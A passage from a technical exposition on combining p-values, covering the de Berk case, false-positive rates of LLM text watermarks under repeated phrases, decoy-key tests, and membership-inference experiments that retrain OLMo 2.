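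The nurse in Meester and colleagues' title is Lucia de Berk, whom a Dutch court sentenced to life imprisonment in 2003. A statistician had multiplied p-values from three wards and reported a probability of 1 in 342 million that chance would produce so many incidents in an innocent nurse's shifts. Fisher's method turns a product of that size into about 1 in 1.6 million. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, put the result of Fisher's method at 1 in a thousand, which doesn't follow from that product. The correct formula could not have fixed the data, because hospital staff who already suspected de Berk had compiled some of the figures, and many of the incidents were misclassified. A court acquitted her in 2010.

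The same error has appeared in research on watermarks. Niess and Kern (2024), in *Stylometric Watermarks for Large Language Models*, hide a watermark in the first letters of generated sentences and in words related to a particular sense or part of the body. A key derived from the previous sentence determines which letter and which kind of word to favour. To detect the watermark, they pool the sentences' word scores with Stouffer's method and convert the result into a p-value. They multiply this p-value by a binomial probability for the number of matching letters and call the product the overall p-value, with a threshold of 0.05.

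The binomial factor is also flawed, because it is the probability of exactly the observed number of matches, while a p-value should be the probability of at least that many. Take an unmarked text with ten sentences to check, where each first letter matches by chance with probability 1/26. The probability of exactly two matches is 0.049, which is below the threshold, so the detector flags the text regardless of the word feature. If the word feature had a valid, uniform p-value, the overall false-positive rate for such texts would be about 15%.

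Niess and Kern found far fewer false positives than that, 3 among 156 unmarked responses, but this doesn't show that multiplying the p-values is valid. If the word feature's p-values were uniform, roughly a fifth to a quarter of unmarked texts with five to ten checked sentences would have a product below 0.1, yet only 6 of the 156 did. The word feature's p-values must therefore have been too large on unmarked text, which offset the error from multiplying. That would also help explain why the word feature alone detected only about one in seven watermarked texts.

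A follow-up paper, *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Niess and Kern, 2024), corrects the binomial factor but multiplies in the p-value of a third feature, a standard watermark that favours a secret list of tokens. Multiplying three valid, uniform p-values would give a false-positive rate of 42% at the 0.05 threshold, yet the detector flagged only 0.3% to 2.4% of human texts. This is partly because a text without any matching first letter now gets a p-value of exactly 1 for that feature, as happens in about two thirds of unmarked texts with ten checked sentences. The low rate therefore depends on the particular features, and replacing the letter feature with one whose p-values were uniform on human text would raise it, even at the same threshold.

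## Watermark scores on text written by people

The null distribution of a watermark score follows from the watermark's design, so there is no need to estimate it from reference texts. It fits most human writing well but is inaccurate when phrases repeat, and pooling scores can increase this error instead of averaging it out.

### From a document to a z-score

To write each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and then picks one at random, with higher logits more likely to be picked�. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard watermark that changes the logits before the pick. A hash function turns a secret key and the last few tokens (the context) into a number that looks random. That number determines which fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, often a quarter,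 forms the "green list" for the next position. The generator adds a small bonus to the logits of green tokens, so they appear more often.

To test a document, the detector needs the text, the key and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), but not the model itself.

1. It splits the document into $T$ tokens.
2. For each token, it hashes the key with the preceding context and rebuilds the green list for that position.
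3. It counts the tokens that are on their green lists. Call this count $s$.
4. It subtracts the count expected by chance and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{s - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 60 green tokens gets a z-score of 1.6.

These numbers don't depend on who wrote the text or how. A person without the key chooses words independently of the green lists, so the calculation can treat the text as fixed and the key as random. Each distinct pair of a context and the token after it is then like a separate coin toss that comes up green with probability $\gamma$. Membership inference has no such guarantee, because its expected score depends on what ordinary text looks like.

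The argument relies on distinct pairs and a freshly drawn random key. Real texts repeat pairs, though, and a company may use one key for millions of documents.

The choice of tokenizer can also cause false positives. Different tokenizers produce different tokens and green lists, so an analyst who doesn't know which model wrote a text may try several. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) flagged a human text if its score exceeded the 1% threshold under any of six tokenizers. Depending on the watermark, this flagged 5.4% to 5.8% of human texts, about what six independent tests would give. Pooling each document's highest score would make the error much larger. The highest of six independent standard normal scores averages about 1.27, so a hundred unmarked documents would have an expected Stouffer Z of 12.7. If all the documents could share a source, the analyst should instead test the whole pool once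 per tokenizer and require a p-value below 0.05/6.

### ByteMark on five human corpora

Wang and Li's own watermark avoids tokenizers by working on bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. A keyed function assigns each byte a number $u$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the byte itself and up to eight bytes before it. The generator favours tokens whose bytes have high numbers. For unmarked text the numbers should be uniform, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. If a document has $m$ distinct pairs of context and byte, and their numbers average $\bar{u}$, the z-score is

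$$z = \sqrt{12m}\left(\bar{u} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

To check this, Wang and Li scored 1,000 English web pages from the C4 corpus, 1,000 Wikipedia texts, 1,000 answers from a question-answering dataset (LFQA), and 1,500 web pages each in Chinese and German. They cut every document to 400 characters and scored it under five different keys, which gave 5,000 or 7,500 scores per corpus. They repeated this for two counting methods, one that counted each distinct pair once and one that counted every occurrence as if it were independent. In theory, the scores should have a standard deviation of 1, and 2.28% of them should exceed 2.

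| Corpus | SD, each pair once | SD, every occurrence | Above 2, each pair once | Above 2, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| LFQA | 1.01 | 1.05 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Chinese web pages | 0.98 | 1.33 | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| German web pages | 0.98 | 1.14 | 2.1% | 4.0% |

The average score was within 0.025 of zero in every corpus with both counting methods. Counting each pair once kept the spread very close to 1. Counting every occurrence worked acceptably for English but not for Chinese, where more than twice as many scores as expected exceeded 2.

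Suppose an analyst pools Chinese documents scored in the second way. If the documents are independent, the Stouffer Z has a standard deviation of 1.33, and the probability of exceeding the usual threshold is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.645}{1.33}\right) \approx 0.11$$

For the Chinese documents, the nominal 5% test therefore has a false-positive rate of about 11%, however many documents are pooled. For the German documents, the rate is about 7%. A nominal 0.1% test on the Chinese documents would have a false-positive rate of about 1%, ten times the nominal rate.

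The Chinese scores also differ in shape from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.33, which would put 6.6% of scores above 2 and 0.13% above 4. Wang and Li found 5.1% and 0.48%. This pattern would arise if most of the documents scored roughly as expected and a minority were extremely repetitive. An analyst could then fix much of the problem by finding the repetitive ones.

### Repeats within a document

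When a pair of context and token occurs again, the hash gives the same result again. If "of the" is green the first time, it will be green all twenty times, so the twenty occurrences contain only one coin toss. Wang and Li work out what this does to the variance. If a document has $N$ positions and pair $i$ occurs $A_i$ times, the score that counts every occurrence has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{\sum_i A_i^2}{N}$$

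The variance of a document's z-score is the average, over all positions, of how often the pair at that position occurs in the document. It equals 1 only if no pair repeats. In a text of 200 tokens where ten pairs occur ten times each and another hundred occur once, the variance is $(10 \times 100 + 100)/200 = 5.5$. The standard deviation is therefore 2.3, and a one-sided 5% test on this document gives a false positive about 24% of the time.

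Applied to ByteMark, the formula implies that the average position in the Chinese excerpts held a pair that occurred about 1.8 times, which is the square of 1.33. The effect is probably largest in Chinese because the usual encoding stores each Chinese character in three bytes. A context of eight bytes therefore covers fewer than three Chinese characters, but a whole English word or more. If every occurrence counted, longer documents would do worse than these 400-character excerpts because a pair would have more room to repeat.

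A single unmarked document can get a very high score. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unmarked text about a genus of thrips, a kind of insect. Its formatting repeats the same tokens many times, and the green-list test gave it a p-value of $10^{-21}$, which corresponds to a z-score of about 9.5. Adding it to 99 unmarked documents whose z-scores follow a standard normal distribution would raise the Stouffer Z by 0.95 and the false-positive rate from 5% to about 24%.

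### The same phrase in many documents

The 11% for Chinese assumes that the documents are independent, which isn't quite true if they all share a key. A pair that is green in one document is green in every other document that contains it. If two documents have $m_1$ and $m_2$ distinct pairs, of which they share $c$, their z-scores have correlation

$$\rho = \frac{c}{\sqrt{m_1 m_2}}$$

This is true even if each document counts its own pairs only once. If two documents have 200 pairs each and share two of them, their scores have a correlation of 0.01. When every two documents in a pool of 1,000 are correlated this much, the pool's false-positive rate is about 31%.

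Documents share fewer pairs when the context is longer. In most of their experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a context of one token, so a pair is two consecutive tokens. Two English texts of a few hundred words could easily have more than two such pairs in common. With a context of four tokens, documents must share a run of five tokens to have a pair in common. Shared runs of that length are much rarer in ordinary prose, but pages from the same website may share a menu, licence notice or template.

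The figure of 31% is also an average over keys, and the analyst has only one key. If the shared phrases are greener than average under that key by one standard deviation of the variation between keys, a pool of 1,000 documents gives a false alarm about 94% of the time. If the phrases are less green than average by the same amount, the test almost never gives a false alarm, but it also misses many real watermarks. Testing a second pool of similar documents does not help, because the same phrases push the result in the same direction.

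Wang and Li combined the scores from all five keys, so their measurements don't show how large this effect is. Suppose the average score for a corpus varied between keys with a standard deviation of 0.05. That would amount to a correlation of 0.0025 and give a pool of 1,000 documents a false-positive rate of about 19%. Yet the average over five keys would usually still be within a few hundredths of zero, as it was in their data. Measuring the effect would require scoring a large body of human text under many keys and comparing the averages for each key.

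### Counting each pair once

The simplest remedy for repetition is to skip any pair that the detector has already scored. Fernandez and colleagues tested this on 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens in many languages, whereas earlier work had checked false-positive rates on only about 500 texts. They scored each text under ten keys, which gave a million tests of each watermark at each context length. Ordinary z-tests produced far more false positives than the theory predicted. Longer contexts reduced the excess, but they estimate that reliable p-values would need contexts of well over eight tokens, which make a watermark easier to destroy by editing. Replacing the normal distribution with an exact one removed some of the excess. When they also counted each pair only once, the false-positive rates matched the theory, except when the watermark used no context.

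In that exceptional case there were still slightly too many false positives. A likely reason is that a watermark without context has the same green list everywhere, so each key fixes whether "the" is green. Even a million tests therefore include only ten independent draws for the most common words.

Wang and Li show that skipping repeats does not weaken the test if the watermark raises the expected score of every distinct pair equally. The alternative is to keep all the occurrences and divide by the correct, larger standard deviation. For the 200-token text in which ten pairs each occur ten times, this gives an expected z-score only 57% as high as counting each pair once.

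Removing repeats within documents still leaves the phrases that documents share. The analyst can avoid scoring those more than once by keeping one list of scored pairs for the entire pool. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Its watermark uses a key to influence which action the agent picks. Since one task may involve only a couple of choices, its detector pools choices from many tasks and removes duplicates, so that no two use the same random number.

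Gao and colleagues also ran the detector with a wrong key, which should give pooled z-scores near zero. On short tasks that involved calling software tools, the scores averaged −0.16. But on simulated household tasks, with 23 to 25 steps each, they averaged −4.53 over three runs in familiar environments and −2.43 in unfamiliar ones. An average of −4.53 is very hard to explain by chance, but with about 3,000 choices in the pool, an average error of only 0.08 standard deviations per choice would produce it.

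Gao and colleagues call this harmless because a negative error can't cause false alarms in a one-sided test. That is true for the key they tried, but the cause is unknown, so another key might produce a positive error. A green-list watermark that they ran for comparison had an average wrong-key score of +1.99 in the unfamiliar environments, above the usual threshold of 1.645.

### Exact p-values for short texts

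Even without repetition, the normal approximation is poor for very short texts. If five of ten tokens are green and $\gamma = 0.25$, the z-score is 1.83, and the normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.034. The exact binomial probability of five or more green tokens is 0.078, so the text is not significant at the 5% level, although the approximation suggests it is.

In longer texts, the error occurs farther out in the tail. For a text of 256 tokens with 97 green ones, the normal distribution gives a p-value of about one in a million, but the exact value is about 3.5 in a million.

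Converting each document's exact p-value back into a z-score before pooling makes the pooled test too cautious, as it does for other scores based on counts. The converted z-scores are too low by the equivalent of about half a token, so for documents of 200 tokens they average −0.08 instead of 0. In a pool of 1,000 documents, this shifts the Stouffer Z by −2.6. The problem is worse for ten-token texts, because about one unmarked text in 18 has no green tokens and so gets a z-score of minus infinity.

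The original z-score doesn't have this problem. It takes only certain values, but if no pair repeats, its mean is exactly 0 and its variance exactly 1, and the pooled sum soon becomes close to normal. An analyst who wants an exact p-value for the pool can add up all the green tokens and make a single binomial calculation, provided no pair occurs more than once anywhere in the pool.

*Federated epidemic surveillance* describes the same problem with disease counts from different sources. The error in Stouffer's method there shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as the half-token error does. Fisher's method was more reliable when the counts were small and the testing period was short, as with insurance claims for confirmed COVID-19. ByteMark largely avoids the problem because its byte scores are continuous, and Wang and Li give the exact distribution of the summed scores for any number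 of bytes.

### Ranking the true key among decoys

All these corrections depend on the analyst knowing what is wrong with the null distribution. A different approach is to measure it with other keys. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, use this to test whether someone trained a model on another model's watermarked output. They calculate a score for the true key and for $M$ decoy keys, which come from the same random generator but which nobody used for watermarking. If $R$ decoys score at least as high as the true key, the p-value is

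$$p = \frac{1 + R}{M + 1}$$

Without a watermark, the true key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, because nothing distinguishes it from the decoys. This doesn't require the scores to be normal or independent, or to have a known mean. Ties count against the true key, which makes the test slightly conservative.

The same method works for a pool of documents. The analyst calculates the Stouffer Z for the whole pool under the true key and again under each decoy. Repeated phrases affect all the keys in the same way, whether they occur within one document or across many. Suppose the true key gives $Z = 4$, which would normally mean a p-value of 0.00003. If 30 of 999 decoys also reach 4, the p-value is 31/1,000, or about 0.03. The result is still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence is much weaker.

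With $M$ decoys, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(M+1)$, which occurs when the true key beats every decoy. A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 decoys, 0.01 requires 99 and 0.001 requires 999. Gao and colleagues' single wrong key could expose a problem, but a ranking with one decoy cannot give a p-value below 0.5. For green lists, extra keys take little compute because the detector only has to repeat the hashing. Chang and colleagues' test takes more because the original model has to generate fresh text under every key. An analyst who needs a smaller p-value can also fit a normal curve to the decoys' scores and measure how far out the true key's score lies, but this again assumes normality in the tail, where that assumption is least reliable.

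Chang and colleagues note that the guarantee holds on average over the random choice of the true key, so it doesn't protect an analyst who has drawn an unlucky one. If common English phrases are unusually green under the true key, that key will rank high on many collections of English text. Running the same ranking on similar documents from before the watermark existed is a useful check. If the true key ranks near the top there too, the phrases are probably the cause.

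### Documents of unequal length

The Stouffer Z gives every document the same weight, so a paragraph counts as much as a book. A weighted version with weights $w_i$ is

$$Z_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

which is still standard normal if the scores are independent standard normal variables. For a green-list watermark, let document $i$ have $T_i$ scored tokens, of which $s_i$ are green, and choose $w_i = \sqrt{T_i}$. The square roots then cancel the ones in the individual z-scores, which leaves

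$$Z_w = \frac{\sum_i s_i - \gamma\sum_i T_i}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\sum_i T_i}}$$

This equals the z-score the detector would give if it treated the whole pool as one long document. If the detector skips repeats, $T_i$ is the number of pairs it scored.

The weights make a large difference when document lengths vary a lot. Suppose a pool has nine documents of 100 tokens and one of 10,000, all with the same weak watermark. If the expected z-scores are 0.3 for the short documents and 3 for the long one, the unweighted test has 56% power at the 5% level and the weighted test has 93%.

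Statisticians have argued about which weights to use. Whitlock (2005), in *Combining probability from independent tests*, used simulations to show that a weighted test has more power than the unweighted version or Fisher's method. Chen replied in 2011 that a weighted form of Fisher's method, due to Lancaster, did better. Zaykin points out that both had weighted studies by sample size, although the best weights for studies of the same population are the square roots of the sample sizes. Lipták had recommended square-root weights in 1958 for cases where only the sample sizes are known.

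In Zaykin's simulations of eight studies with a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations, the test weighted by the square root of sample size had 80.7% power at the 5% level, the same as a single test on all the raw data. Lancaster's method had 80.6%. A direct calculation for the same setup gives about 65% power for the unweighted test, 77% with weights equal to sample size, and 81% with square-root weights. Weighting by sample size already gives most of the gain, so the dispute over which weights to use was about a difference of roughly 4 percentage points.

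The square-root rule assumes that the effect is equally strong everywhere. When Zaykin let the effect size vary between studies, weights that also used each study's true effect raised the power from 81% to 87%. But the analyst would have to know those effects beforehand, because estimating them from the same data makes the test invalid. A watermark test can therefore weight documents by length or type of text, but not by their scores.

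When only some documents in a pool carry the watermark, length may be a poor guide to which ones do. In the example with ten documents, the long one accounts for 92% of the variance of the weighted sum. If only the nine short documents are marked, the weighted test has 8% power, while the unweighted one has 21%. *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association* reports simulations in which Stouffer's method, with or without weights, lost power quickly as studies without an effect were added to the pool, while Fisher's method lost power more slowly.

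## Retraining OLMo 2 to see whether pooled documents reveal training

Without a key like a watermark's, an analyst testing whether a model trained on a document would need to know how well the model would predict that document if it hadn't trained on it. To find out, the analyst would have to retrain the model without the document.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this for OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes the training data, the code and many copies of the model saved during training.

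### A coin flip for each pair

AI2 trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a second stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated only the second stage. They started from the checkpoint AI2 had saved just before it, followed AI2's recipe, and reconstructed the order of the training text from AI2's random seed. They replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks of text, about 0.2%, with their own documents. They compared the result with AI2's released run from the same seed, which used the same text in the same order except for the replaced chunks.

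The documents came from 7,814 pairs, mostly arXiv preprints, Wikipedia pages and question-and-answer posts from StackExchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same source and had similar lengths, and the saved copy predicted them about equally well. A coin flip decided which one went into training and which stayed out.

The main results use 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared only once. Of these pairs, 2,232 were of arXiv papers or excerpts, 1,600 were of Wikipedia pages and 1,000 were of StackExchange posts. Before training, the researchers searched all of AI2's released training data for these documents and replaced any that shared 40 or more consecutive words with it.

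They measured each document's gain, which is the difference between the two models' average log-probability per token:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{retrained}}(d) - L_{\text{released}}(d)$$

A gain of 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per token means the retrained model gives the document's tokens about 2% more probability on average.

The thousands of other insertions also changed the model and affected each document's gain, so the researchers subtracted the gain of its partner, which was left out of training. The difference averaged +0.0221 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, and was positive in 85.4% of pairs. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.71.

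### One document or thirteen pairs

To test single documents, Banaei and colleagues set a threshold that only 1% of the held-out partners exceeded. Just 3.8% of the members (the documents used in training) exceeded it. With a threshold for 0.1% false positives, the test identified 0.19% of members. A randomly chosen member scored higher than a randomly chosen non-member 76.7% of the time, but the two groups' scores overlapped too much for the test to identify more than a small fraction of members.

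The proportion of flagged documents that are members also depends on the proportion of screened documents that are. If half of the screened documents are members, about 79% of the flagged documents will be members. If 5% are, the figure is 17%, and if 0.2% are, it is below 1%.

With a separate threshold for each source, the test identified 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Training had raised the probability of both by a similar amount (+0.0251 and +0.0232), but the gains varied much less among the posts, which made a shift of that size easier to detect.

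Pooling reduces this variation. If we divide each pair's difference by 0.0309, we get a score that averages 0.71 when training used the suspect document. The formula for 80% power at the 5% level then gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3$$

which rounds up to 13 pairs. Their expected Stouffer Z is $0.71\sqrt{13}$, or about 2.6. The researchers actually used a paired t-test, which is the same calculation except that it estimates the standard deviation from the pairs themselves and has a slightly higher threshold. When they repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test rejected the null hypothesis 81% of the time.

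These figures depend on a comparison with a model whose training data differs only in the suspect documents. No outside auditor would have such a model, so the researchers also tried two more realistic comparisons.

| Comparison model | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| AI2's run from the same seed | 3.8% | 13 |
| AI2's run from another seed | 3.7% | 14 |
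| The copy saved before mid-training | 1.3% | 87 |

A comparison model trained from another seed works almost as well as one trained from the same seed. But AI2's second run used exactly the same data in a different order, and an auditor who had to guess the data would probably do worse. Anyone can use the saved copy, but it has missed 50 billion tokens of training, so the comparison is noisier. Without a comparison model, the best of seven common scores ranked a member above a non-member only 56.6% of the time.

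There are other reasons not to treat 13 as a general requirement. The experiment covers one small model and repeats only the last stage of its training, not the 4-trillion-token stage before it. For documents inserted in the first sixth of that last stage, at most 21% of the initial effect remained at the end. Late insertions faded less but had a smaller initial effect because the model was learning more slowly, so early and late documents ended up about equally detectable. Every inserted document also started at the beginning of a chunk, which may have made it easier to detect. The search could have missed shorter or paraphrased overlaps with AI2's data. The researchers had also fixed only the basic score in advance and added the pooled tests later.

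Further training and repetition also change the number of pairs an auditor needs. When the researchers put both models through AI2's procedure for turning OLMo 2 into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, but the effect size fell to 0.55, which requires 21 pairs by the same formula. For arXiv papers alone, the effect size was 0.61 after one exposure, which requires 17 pairs, and 0.88 after two, which requires 8.

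### If training used only half or a tenth of the suspects

In every test so far, training had used all of the suspect documents. If it used only a share $\varepsilon$ of them, the earlier formula for a mixed pool gives

$$n \approx \frac{12.3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The auditor needs about 49 pairs if training used half of the suspects, and about 1,230 if it used a tenth. These figures are slightly too low, because a mixture of used and unused documents varies more than either group does separately. The extra variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) \times 0.71^2$. If both groups are equally variable, this raises the figures to about 55 and 1,280.

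Ruling out other systematic differences between suspects and partners may be harder than collecting 1,230 pairs. When a tenth of the suspects were used in training, the average difference between suspects and partners is only 0.0022 nats per token. Any other systematic difference of that size would produce the same result, and the retrained model showed some that were more than ten times larger.

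### Papers the model never saw

Documents that stayed out of training also gained, so the gains don't measure only membership. The held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, Wikipedia pages 0.0107, and StackExchange posts 0.0066. A separate group of arXiv papers that had never been candidates for insertion gained 0.0440, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the partners.

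The likely reason is that arXiv papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. Training on thousands of papers made the model better at predicting papers in general. For arXiv, this general improvement was larger than the effect of membership (+0.0232). An inserted paper gained about 0.065 in total, so attributing the whole gain to membership would overstate the membership effect almost threefold.

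Banaei and colleagues can't completely rule out another cause, because their run used different hardware and slightly different software from AI2's. But two of AI2's own runs also used different numbers of processors, and they differed by an average of only 0.0001 nats per token on text that was in neither run's training data. It would also be quite a coincidence if a technical difference had its largest effect on the source that supplied most of the inserted text. The link between inserted text and gain is less clear for the smaller sources, where the size of the gain didn't follow the number of inserted tokens.

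The researchers then tested what happens when an auditor chooses the wrong comparison. They compared the gains of 13 arXiv papers with those of StackExchange posts, none of which the model had been trained on. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data.

A rough calculation shows why. The two sources' average gains differ by 0.0355 nats per token. For arXiv pairs, the standard deviation of the difference was about 0.038, which suggests about 0.027 for a single paper if partners vary independently. StackExchange posts vary much less and can be ignored here. Thirteen papers then have an expected Z of

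$$\frac{0.0355}{0.027}\sqrt{13} \approx 4.7$$

This is almost twice what 13 genuine members produce against properly matched partners. Testing more papers would make the false alarm more certain, because Stouffer's method multiplies the mean error in the z-scores by $\sqrt{n}$.

A few mismatched pairs matter when the real signal is weak. An unseen arXiv paper gained 0.0314 nats per token more than an unseen Wikipedia page. If 7% of the pairs in an audit compared an arXiv suspect with a Wikipedia partner, the average difference would be 0.0022 nats per token, the same as we would expect if training had used a tenth of the suspects.

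### Pooling scores that only look standardised

The researchers also calculated a standardised score for each document by dividing its gain by a standard error estimated from the document's own tokens, allowing for correlation between neighbouring tokens. This score is easy to mistake for a z-score. If the tokens were the only source of noise, documents outside the training data would have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

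The held-out documents' scores had a mean of +3.2 and a standard deviation of 3.2. A threshold of 2.33, which should flag 1% of them, flagged 48%.

Now suppose an analyst pools $n$ of these scores with Stouffer's method and uses the standard normal distribution as the null. For documents that the model never saw,

$$\mathrm{E}[Z] = 3.2\sqrt{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(Z) = 3.2$$

With 13 such documents, the expected Z is 11.5, which corresponds to a p-value below $10^{-30}$. A nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm about 93% of the time with four documents and 99.9% of the time with thirteen. (These rates treat the pooled score as normal, which is only roughly true for so few documents.)

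The spread is wrong because the standard error measures only token noise, the small change we would see if we tested the same document again with a fresh sample of similar tokens. But training also affected some documents more than others, for reasons unrelated to the sample of tokens. Token noise accounted for just 17% of the variance of the difference between partners in the main pairs, and 9% for arXiv papers. At 9%, the true standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{0.09}$, or about 3.3 times the standard deviation from token noise alone. The problem is worse for longer documents, because the standard error shrinks with length while the variation between documents remains.

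An analyst who noticed this might subtract 3.2 from every score and divide by 3.2. This correction would work for a pool with the same mix of sources as the held-out documents. But a pool of arXiv papers would still score too high, because the average of 3.2 includes Wikipedia and StackExchange, where the general improvement was smaller.

The standardised scores are useful if the analyst compares each document's score with its matched partner's. The effect size is then 1.04, and 7 pairs are enough for 80% power, compared with 13 for the plain gains. Banaei and colleagues use the standardised scores only for these paired comparisons and for ranking documents, and they warn against reading them as p-values.

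### Mismatches that are harder to notice

Few auditors would compare research papers with forum posts. But false alarms also occur with comparisons that seem reasonable.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference, which compares a suspect collection with text the model has not seen. The tests used OLMo 2 models of three sizes and two sets of questions for evaluating language models, MMLU and DROP. Each set has a training portion and a test portion, so the obvious approach is to compare one with the other. The method wrongly indicated that all three models had trained on the training portions of both sets, probably because the two portions differ in difficulty or style. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests on unseen parts of the Pile, a large text collection, where the reference text was a much closer match.

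Even random splitting can produce a false positive if the analyst splits whole posts but tests passages from them. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, randomly divided one blogger's posts into three groups. They trained a model on the first group and compared the second with the third, neither of which the model had seen. Dataset inference falsely indicated membership, with a p-value of 0.002 when they used five passages per post and below 0.001 when they used 10 to 25.

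The false alarms probably arose because Zhao and colleagues shuffled the posts but tested the passages. Passages from the same post are not independent because, as they point out, each post has its own subject and vocabulary. If each post has 25 passages whose scores have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is $1 + 24 \times 0.2 = 5.8$ times what the test assumes, and the false-positive rate at a nominal 5% is about 25%. Averaging each post's passage scores into one score before testing would avoid this error.

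Another way to create a partner is to change one word of the suspect text. This keeps the subject, author and length the same, but it introduces a difference unrelated to training. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this on sentences from six famous novels, using models whose training data are public and searchable. In over 90% of pairs, the model predicted the original better than the edited version, by about 0.4 nats per token. The gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once in the training data or a hundred times, so it reflects the author's choice of word, not memorization. The gap is also 18 times the average effect that one exposure had on OLMo 2.

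Nik Khah also avoided partners by testing two models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, on the same 747 sentences. The models had trained on different collections. If exposure leaves a trace, each model should have relatively lower loss, meaning it predicts the text better, on sentences that its own collection contains more often. For models of about 7 billion parameters, the correlation between relative exposure and relative loss was −0.94 across the six novels, but only −0.08 among sentences from the same novel. The strong correlation across novels may arise because one model is better at Melville and the other at Conan Doyle, though six novels are too few to settle the matter. Pooling the sentences without regard to the novel would have mixed this difference with the effect of exposure.

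Careful matching reduces these problems, but only for the characteristics the analyst thinks to match. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares OLMo 2's training documents with unseen ones from the same sources, and also matches them on quality, date and vocabulary. A common score, the average log-probability of a document's least likely tokens, ranked the training documents above the unseen ones 66% of the time. It did so only 53% of the time on Banaei and colleagues' pairs, which were also matched on how hard the documents were to predict. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the models, so difficulty may explain only part of the gap.

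### Choosing at random before publication

Choosing by coin flip which partner in each pair goes into training deals with characteristics that nobody thought to match. If being in training had no effect, either partner would be equally likely to have the higher gain, and swapping their labels would only reverse the sign of the difference. Banaei and colleagues therefore built a null distribution from the data by reversing the signs of the differences at random, calculating the average, and repeating this 100,000 times. None of these averages reached the real one, which was 40 standard deviations from zero. The test doesn't require the gains to be normally distributed, and a general improvement on arXiv papers can't cause a false positive as long as both partners are arXiv papers.

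An outside auditor can't randomly choose which documents go into a company's training data. But an author with pairs of similar unpublished articles could publish one from each pair, chosen at random, and keep the other private for a later test.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the random choice has to be made before training. They object to collecting unseen documents afterwards, even if those documents match the suspect one in subject and style. The false-positive rate is how often the test would flag the suspect document if the developer retrained the model without it. An auditor has only one model, and testing it on a thousand other documents can't show whether its result on the suspect document is unusual among models trained without that document.

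If the owner chose the text at random, there is no need to imagine other models, because the owner can rank it among the alternatives, like a true watermark key among decoys. The owner picks a text uniformly from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible texts, publishes only that one, and later claims membership if it is among the $k$ that the model predicts best. If the model is independent of the choice, then

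$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later compare how well a model predicts that number with how well it predicts 999 other random numbers. If the real number is among the ten that the model predicts best, the publisher can claim that the model was trained on the article, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

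Independence is hard to ensure because a model can learn about a published text from other sources. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The same could happen on a smaller scale if an author publishes one of two articles and other websites quote it. A random number hidden in a page's code is much safer, since nobody is likely to write about it.

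*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) develops this idea for collections of documents. The owner uses a secret random seed to generate a string of characters and adds the same string to many documents before release. To test a model, the owner measures its loss on that string and on many other strings generated from fresh seeds. The losses on the other strings form the null distribution for the real string's z-score. The sign is reversed here so that an unusually low loss gives a high score.

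In experiments with small models, longer strings gave clearer results because their losses varied less. Adding the string to more documents also helped, but made little difference beyond about 200 documents. The signal was weaker with more unrelated training data and stronger in a larger model.

Nobody had planted such strings in the training data of a very large model, so Wei and colleagues tested BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on strings that were there by accident. They used cryptographic hashes, which look random and sometimes appear in posts about programming. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the training data. One long hash had a score of about 10 after only 12 occurrences, but some short ones needed more than 100. Occurrences within the same document seemed to help detection less, so the number of separate documents may matter more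 than the total number of occurrences.

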